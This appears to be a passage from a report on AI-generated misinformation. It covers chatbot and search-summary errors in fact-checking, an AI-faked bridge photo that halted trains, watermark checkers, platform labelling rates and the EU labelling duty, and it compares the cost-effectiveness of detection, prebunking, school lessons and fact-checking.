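In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before its article appeared and six afterwards. In some cases, several chatbots made mistakes about the same claim. In 14 of the 33 earlier cases, at least one chatbot accepted a fabricated or altered picture or video as real, such as an AI-made view through a broken Ryanair cabin window. In another ten, a chatbot tied footage or a photograph to the wrong event. Grok and ChatGPT both placed a fire near Glasgow Central Station in Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT made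 its answer sound well researched by adding an Israeli broadcaster, a date and a street name, all of them wrong.

In one case of the opposite error, Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-made, and repeated the mistake after Full Fact published the correct explanation. Someone who wanted to deny a real event could have quoted that answer, as Netanyahu's doubters quoted Hive.

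Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors don't amount to an error rate. The questions were also the hardest kind, because the claims were new or confusing enough to need a fact check and nobody had yet published the answer. After Full Fact published its articles, every chatbot that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly, as did every one that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video in Bengali for an election celebration. In those cases, a person's research established the facts and the chatbots repeated them, sometimes only days later. Someone who understood Bengali could have explained the campaign video in a few minutes.

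Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the ordinary Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. OpenAI also pointed out that the test did not use the consumer version of ChatGPT, and that the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the pictures or videos. These criticisms are fair, and newer models probably do better. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted the company, when many of the fact checks were already online, so the result doesn't show what Gemini would have told a reader when the claims first appeared.

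Fake news articles can also mislead chatbots. Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. It cited fake news articles of the kind that Full Fact often debunks. A lateral reader who looked up those sites would probably have rejected the story within minutes. With thousands of undisclosed AI-written news sites online, a search about an invented quarrel is likely to find more pages repeating it than denying it.

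The summaries that search engines write have the same weakness. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes searches with still frames from misleading videos. Google Lens finds pictures similar to one that a user selects, and fact-checkers often use it first. For at least ten videos, the AI summary above the results failed to recognize fake footage or made false claims about it. Four summaries repeated a claim that Full Fact had already debunked:

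| What the footage showed | What the summary claimed |
|---|---|
| A crowd on a beach, apparently in Goa, India | People gathered on Dover Beach in England |
| A plane taking off from Heathrow in May 2024 | The Air India plane that crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025 |
| A burning mosque in Indonesia | A burning mosque in Barcelona |
| A crowd with Palestinian flags in December 2023 | The funeral of Pope Francis in April 2025 |

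Google replied that the summaries rarely invent facts and that the errors came from the search results, which included posts pairing the picture with a false caption. That explanation describes the copied-source problem. An earlier copy with a reliable date would have been enough to disprove the claims about the plane and the crowd with flags, since footage from before an event cannot show it. Full Fact's corrections were already online, so a reader who skipped the summary and opened a few results might have found them in a minute or two. A detector would not have helped with any of the four, because cameras recorded them all.

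Tests on larger samples suggest that chatbots answer questions about the news well but are worse at catching false claims. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports on six chatbots that answered 2,100 same-day news questions from six regions in February 2026. Many got over 90% of the multiple-choice questions right, though they did worse in Hindi. Accuracy fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. People checking a rumor usually ask this kind of question, because they take the premise from the rumor.

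Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes 3,136 prompts put to four leading chatbots. Nearly 36% of answers to election questions contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This may be compatible with the high scores on multiple-choice questions, because longer answers give a chatbot more chances to be wrong. An answer with ten separate statements, each 96% likely to be right, would contain an error about a third of the time.

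The quality of the evidence matters at least as much as the model. In the study behind Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models that relied on memory had F1 scores between 0.1 and 0.3, averaged over all verdicts. Extra reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped more, but unevenly, and evidence that people had selected in advance also helped. In the American experiments on searching, people who got unreliable results likewise came to believe more false articles. A chatbot connected to a collection of fact checks may therefore check claims better than one that searches the open web, although it can cover only claims that somebody has already investigated.

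### When the fake arrived first

During the war with Iran, an account on X posted an AI-made video of the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, the world's tallest building, collapsing. Twenty hours later the video had 10 million views and no Community Note. When a note appeared a few hours after that, the video had more than 12 million views, according to Chopra. The slow correction was avoidable because the claim was easy to check. Every major news site would have led with the collapse within minutes, so a search that found no reports after half an hour would have been strong evidence that the video was fake.

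In the first month of the war, AFP published more than 500 debunks of false claims about it. Between a fifth and a quarter of those claims used AI. Even a perfect AI detector would therefore have identified at most about a quarter of them. AFP's fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, so the share of all false posts that used AI may differ.

News organizations can also fail to check a source, and their mistakes then mislead readers who check properly. After an earthquake in Afghanistan in 2025, MailOnline, the *Daily Express*, the *Mirror*, the *Sun* and the *Times* published pictures of ruined buildings under a moonlit sky. Full Fact concluded in *'Afghanistan earthquake' images used by major UK media outlets* (2025) that AI had very likely made them. Four of the outlets credited the pictures only to X, and the *Times* gave no credit for the one it used. A reader looking for independent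 confirmation would have found five national outlets publishing these pictures, but at least four had taken them from the same platform.

The outlets removed the pictures after Full Fact contacted them. An editor could have avoided the mistake by finding the account that first posted the pictures and asking who took them and where. If nobody answered, the outlet could have used agency photographs. A detector might have flagged the pictures sooner, and a false alarm would have done little harm because the editor could have chosen another picture. Newsrooms have an advantage over readers because they can reject a doubtful picture without declaring it fake.

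After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake in northwest England on the night of December 3, 2025, someone posted an AI-made picture of Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, with part of its wall gone. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, learned of the picture at 00:30 and immediately stopped all trains over the bridge, according to Misbar (2025). PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) reports that Network Rail sent a team to inspect the bridge and reopened the line by about 2 a.m. The closure delayed 32 passenger and freight trains, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025).

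Kamali and colleagues cite the case as an example of fakes disrupting critical infrastructure, but a detector would not have made it safe for Network Rail to keep trains running. Suppose that, after the earthquake, there was a 5% chance that the bridge really had this damage, and that a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real photographs. A "fake" verdict would have cut the chance of damage to about 0.3%, or one in 340. That is reassuring for a reader deciding whether to share the picture, but too high a risk for a railway to send trains across the bridge. Trained analysts would have helped even less, since those whom Kamali and colleagues taught still misjudged roughly a fifth to a quarter of the images.

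A web search would not have helped either, because few reporters were likely to be at the bridge at half past midnight, so a lack of coverage would have meant almost nothing. Inspecting the bridge in person worked. Peter Hendy, the British rail minister, defended this approach in *Railways*, a written answer to Parliament (Hendy, 2025). He explained that Network Rail treated the picture like an unconfirmed phone call from a member of the public. In such cases it stops trains first and then compares information from drivers, security cameras, sensors on structures and staff on the ground.

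That policy limits the disruption from a fake to the time an inspection takes, but a hoaxer can repeat the trick with almost no effort, and each stop delays more trains. A detector could help by deciding which of several reported bridges a team should visit first. Cameras and sensors on the bridge could shorten the stop because they show what the railway needs to know, whether the bridge is safe, no matter how the picture was made.

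## Reach, cost and upkeep outside the laboratory

Network Rail took about an hour and a half to check one bridge. A large platform receives millions of posts a day, and a national school system may have hundreds of thousands of pupils in each year group, so a defense that works on one item or in one class may still do little for a population. Which defense scales better depends on how many items or people it reaches, what each one costs, how long the benefit lasts and what upkeep it needs.

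Software examines far more items than people can, at a far lower cost per item. Its advantage is smaller when measured by false beliefs prevented, because most synthetic items are harmless and labels change few people's minds.

### Public checking tools

Google opened its SynthID checker to everyone in October 2026. By May of that year, Google had already marked more than 100 billion images and videos, and people now make a million verification requests a day, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, checking every marked item once would take more than 270 years. Most of those items need no check, and many requests probably concern the same few viral pictures. Still, a public checker, like source checking, helps only when somebody becomes suspicious and decides to look.

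The terms of Google's site also forbid bulk checks by software. In the Gemini app, each user gets about 10 image checks and 10 video checks a day, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. A journalist with 300 pictures from an earthquake would need about a month to check them all in the app. Businesses can use a separate programming interface, which Google announced in May, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception.

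Google's own researchers tested a version of the image watermark meant for partner companies. Rijo reports that their checker still read the watermark in 99.72% of images after the worst alterations they tried, with false alarms held to 0.1%. The next best method reached 83.37%. No comparable figures exist for the public site, whose help text advises people to upload the best copy they have and look for other evidence.

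Other companies opened checkers in 2026, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reviewed:

- OpenAI's reads marks in its own images and audio, but not yet in video.
- Meta's reads a watermark called Content Seal. In July, Reuters found that it missed some of Meta's own pictures after cropping.
- TikTok's covers the products of its parent company, ByteDance.
- Nvidia's looks for traces of any video generator and is meant for newsrooms. The EBU got mixed results from a demonstration version.

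Someone with a picture of unknown origin may therefore have to try several sites. Google's checker reads marks from four companies, and Apple will follow, according to Simons (2026) in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. In August, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of those.

### How much AI content platforms label

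Labels can reach people who never think to check. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, that look for watermarks or provenance data in uploaded files and add a label when they find either.

In October 2025, Indicator tested this by publishing 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on five platforms. It ran a smaller test in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The table also includes two studies of posts by ordinary users, one by the research group AI Forensics and one by the researcher Kuipers. *Drowning in AI Slop* summarizes the March test and Kuipers's study.

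| Study | Posts examined | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | Test posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Test posts on YouTube | about 50% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Test posts on TikTok | about a third |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Test posts on Instagram | 14% |
| AI Forensics, 2025 | AI content on TikTok, two rounds | 42% and 59% |
| Kuipers, 2025 | YouTube Shorts with AI hashtags | 52% |
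| Kuipers, 2025 | TikTok videos with AI hashtags | 38% |

The March test should have been easy for the platforms, because all three AI companies mark the origin of their output. The platforms failed partly because they did not read one another's marks. Meta's generator uses a standard metadata field to record that an image is AI-made. Instagram recognized some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed them, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry body that maintains the standard. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything made with OpenAI's tools. Better engineering could fix much of this, since the information was often already in the file.

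With ordinary posts, much more depends on the poster's honesty. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), AI Forensics reports that the platform had added only one of the TikTok labels it found, and creators had added the rest. In Kuipers's study, creators openly used AI hashtags on their videos, yet about half or more of the videos on TikTok and YouTube combined had no platform label. Someone who wants to deceive will add neither a hashtag nor a label.

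AI Forensics found no significant difference in engagement between labeled and unlabeled AI content on TikTok, though creators chose whether to add a label. That is better news for creators who disclose their use of AI than the studies in which labels reduced engagement. However, among the platforms covered in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal when their own work was mislabeled.

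Platforms have more control over advertisements. Since June 1, 2026, Meta has scanned every ad on Facebook and Instagram and labeled those with AI-made images or video, and advertisers cannot opt out, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*.

### The European labeling duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. The EBU describes it as requiring a label on all AI-generated or modified content, but the duty is much narrower. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains what different groups must do:

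- Companies that provide generative AI systems must put machine-readable marks in the output so that software can detect it. Source code and ordinary editing help are among the exceptions.
- Organizations and professionals who use such systems must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a knowledgeable person has reviewed its substance or an editor has controlled it.

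The Commission excludes personal, non-professional use from the duty to label AI content. A hoaxer who makes a picture of a broken bridge for fun does not have to label it, although the company that provides the generator must mark it. Companies that only pass on other people's AI content are not bound either, according to the law firm William Fry, but the Commission encourages them to preserve existing marks. Article 50 can therefore require a mark in a file without requiring the platform to show it to anyone.

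Systems already on the market on August 2 had until December 2 to meet the marking rule, so it has covered them for only a few days. The rule on visible labels had no such delay, but it does not apply to content made before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. All the studies in the table predate the marking rule, so they cannot show whether it works. The rule should raise the share of synthetic content that carries a mark, but people who run open-source generators on their own computers can remove the marking step.

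### What screening achieves

The number of synthetic items that a detector catches is

items screened × prevalence × sensitivity.

The number of authentic items that it wrongly flags is

items screened × (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate.

Suppose a platform screens 10 million items a day, 2% of them synthetic, and a reviewer spends one minute on each flag. The table's error rates come from the tests described earlier of the chatbot Gemini 3.8 Flash on images from public life and of the best text detectors on fully AI-written English documents. The watermark row is based on Google's own test figures and the assumption that half the synthetic images carry a mark.

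| Tool | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Synthetic items caught | False flags | Review time for false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, images | 60% | 1.6% | 120,000 | 156,800 | 2,613 hours |
| Watermark checker, images | 99.7% of marked images | 0.1% | 99,700 | 9,800 | 163 hours |
| Text detector | 97% | 0.01% | 194,000 | 980 | 16 hours |

With the chatbot, reviewers would have to look at all 276,800 flagged images, since they cannot know in advance which flags are wrong. At one minute per image, that would take about 660 people working seven hours a day. A minute would not be enough to settle many cases, and spending ten minutes per image searching for an original would take 6,600 people. The text detector's flags need hardly any review to establish that AI wrote the text, although the detector would do worse on short, edited or disguised posts.

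The result depends strongly on the share of uploads that are synthetic. In June 2025, AI Forensics found AI content in roughly 25% of the top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok, according to *Drowning in AI Slop*. If 25% of the platform's uploads were synthetic, 93% of the chatbot's flags would be correct, but it would flag about 1.6 million uploads a day, most of them harmless pictures.

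A platform could avoid the review work by labeling every flagged image automatically. Suppose 30% of the synthetic images and 3% of the authentic ones carry false claims, and 1,000 people see each image. The chatbot would flag 36,000 synthetic images with false claims a day, and these would get 36 million views. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the share of people who recognized such claims as false was 2.8 percentage points higher with labels. If labels had the same effect on the platform, they would prevent about a million false beliefs a day.

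But the platform would also label 84,000 synthetic images with true claims and about 152,000 authentic images with true claims. If the label lowered belief in those claims by one point, people would lose about 2.4 million correct beliefs. Labels would do more harm than good unless the drop in belief stayed below about 0.4 points. Automatic labeling multiplies small side effects as efficiently as small benefits, so a platform might do better to use the flags to choose which widely seen posts a person should check.

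Detection also has running costs that do not depend on the number of items checked. Developers must keep retraining detectors for new generators. Watermarks avoid that work, but each new company must cooperate, and someone must regularly test whether the tools detect the marks correctly.

### Prebunking videos and school lessons

For teaching, the corresponding formula is

people helped = reach × share who complete × effect × share retained.

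Roozenbeek and colleagues worked with Jigsaw, a Google unit focused on online threats, to test prebunking videos as YouTube advertisements. They showed the videos to about 5.4 million Americans, and nearly a million watched for at least 30 seconds, at a cost of about 5 cents per view. Within a day, YouTube asked some viewers, and some users who had not seen the videos, a question about a manipulation technique. Viewers were about 5 percentage points more likely to recognize the technique.

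The organizers of CTRL-F, a seven-hour Canadian school program, report that the share of students who left a page to check it rose by 48 percentage points over the program. The table assumes that all 2,278 students in the evaluation by Brodsky and colleagues completed the lessons and improved by that much. It also assumes classes of 25 and a teaching cost of $50 an hour.

| | YouTube videos | CTRL-F lessons |
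|---|---|---|
| Reach | 5.4 million | 2,278 |
| Share who complete | 18% | 100% |
| Effect | 5 points | 48 points |
| People helped at first | 48,600 | 1,093 |
| Cost | $48,600 | $31,900 |
| Cost per person helped | $1 | $29 |

The table shows a far lower cost for the videos but does not account for how much of the effect lasts. YouTube asked its question within a day of viewing, and in the German trial the advantage of a single lesson was no longer detectable after two weeks. If the videos' effect also lasted two weeks and each repetition restored it, the campaign would have to run 26 times to cover a year, raising the cost to $26 for each person helped. That is close to the $29 for CTRL-F, if CTRL-F's effect lasted a year.

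Nobody has shown that the effect of the CTRL-F lessons lasts a year. The best evidence that such effects can last comes from the Indian state of Bihar, where Priyadarshi Amar, Sumitra Badrinathan and colleagues worked with a state agency on a trial with about 13,500 students in 583 villages. Students who took four months of lessons about health misinformation became better at telling true information from false, and they remained better at this four months after the lessons ended. The benefit extended to political misinformation, which the lessons had not covered, and to the students' parents. If the CTRL-F effect lasted only four months, maintaining it for a year would cost about $87 per student helped.

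The two programs also measured different things. The video program tested whether viewers recognized techniques such as scapegoating, but a viewer who does may still believe a calm falsehood. CTRL-F measured whether students left the page, which is only the start of checking a claim. It had no control group, so its real effect is probably smaller than the reported figure. The costs exclude making the videos, training the teachers and writing the lessons.

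Prebunking campaigns can reach large audiences. In 2022, Jigsaw ran prebunking videos in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia about false claims that targeted Ukrainian refugees. It counted 38 million views and reported that the share of viewers who recognized the manipulation techniques rose by up to 8 percentage points. It also ran videos in several EU countries before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. The view count includes repeat views, and recognizing a technique soon after watching is weak evidence of what voters believed on election day.

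A national school program would need a large but manageable number of teachers. Teaching seven hours of lessons to 400,000 pupils in classes of 25 would take 112,000 teaching hours a year, the work of about 140 full-time teachers who each teach 800 hours. If each teacher took four classes, 4,000 teachers would need training, and one seven-hour training day would add 28,000 hours. The program would take much less labor than the screening example, in which 660 reviewers work all year for one platform. However, schools would have to fit the lessons into a full timetable and repeat them for each new year group.

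Good evidence on national programs is scarce, partly because some countries teach every pupil, which leaves no untaught group for a fair comparison. Finland, for example, teaches media literacy across subjects. Adults are harder to reach than pupils because they are not required to attend classes.

Lawmakers have so far done more to require marks on AI-made content than to require media literacy teaching. The European Union's AI Act originally required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this, requiring only that companies take measures to support their understanding. In Britain, Phoebe Arnold of Full Fact told members of Parliament that platforms should have a legal duty to provide effective media literacy, according to Indicator.

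### How far fact-checkers can stretch

Full Fact published four fact checks involving suspected AI content in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025, according to its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025). It presented these counts as an impression of the trend, not a rigorous measurement. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that by October 2026, AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything the organisation checked, similar to AFP's share during the war with Iran. Even with a perfect detector, about three quarters of Full Fact's work would remain.

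Fact-checkers can save time by skipping harmless items. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* assessed 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times. It rated 84% of them substantively false or misleading, but only 41% had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health. Fact-checkers who chose items by potential harm could skip more than half of this set, while a detector would have classed them all alike.

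One fact check can serve many readers. The 112 items drew tens of millions of views, which means at least 20 million in total, or an average of about 180,000 per item. If checking an item takes four hours, that is less than a tenth of a second of work per view. The benefit depends on the correction reaching those viewers in time, but the Community Note on the false Burj Khalifa video appeared only after millions of views.

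Full Fact (2026) builds AI tools that it says let small teams work "at internet scale". Such tools can look for new copies of a claim that has already been checked, so one investigation can cover many posts. But AFP's 500 debunks in a month amount to about 16 a day, while the platform in the screening example would flag 36,000 synthetic images with false claims each day. Even if each debunk covered 100 of those images, fact-checkers would reach fewer than 5% of them. They can keep up only with the falsehoods that spread most widely, and readers will see most of the others before a professional has checked them.
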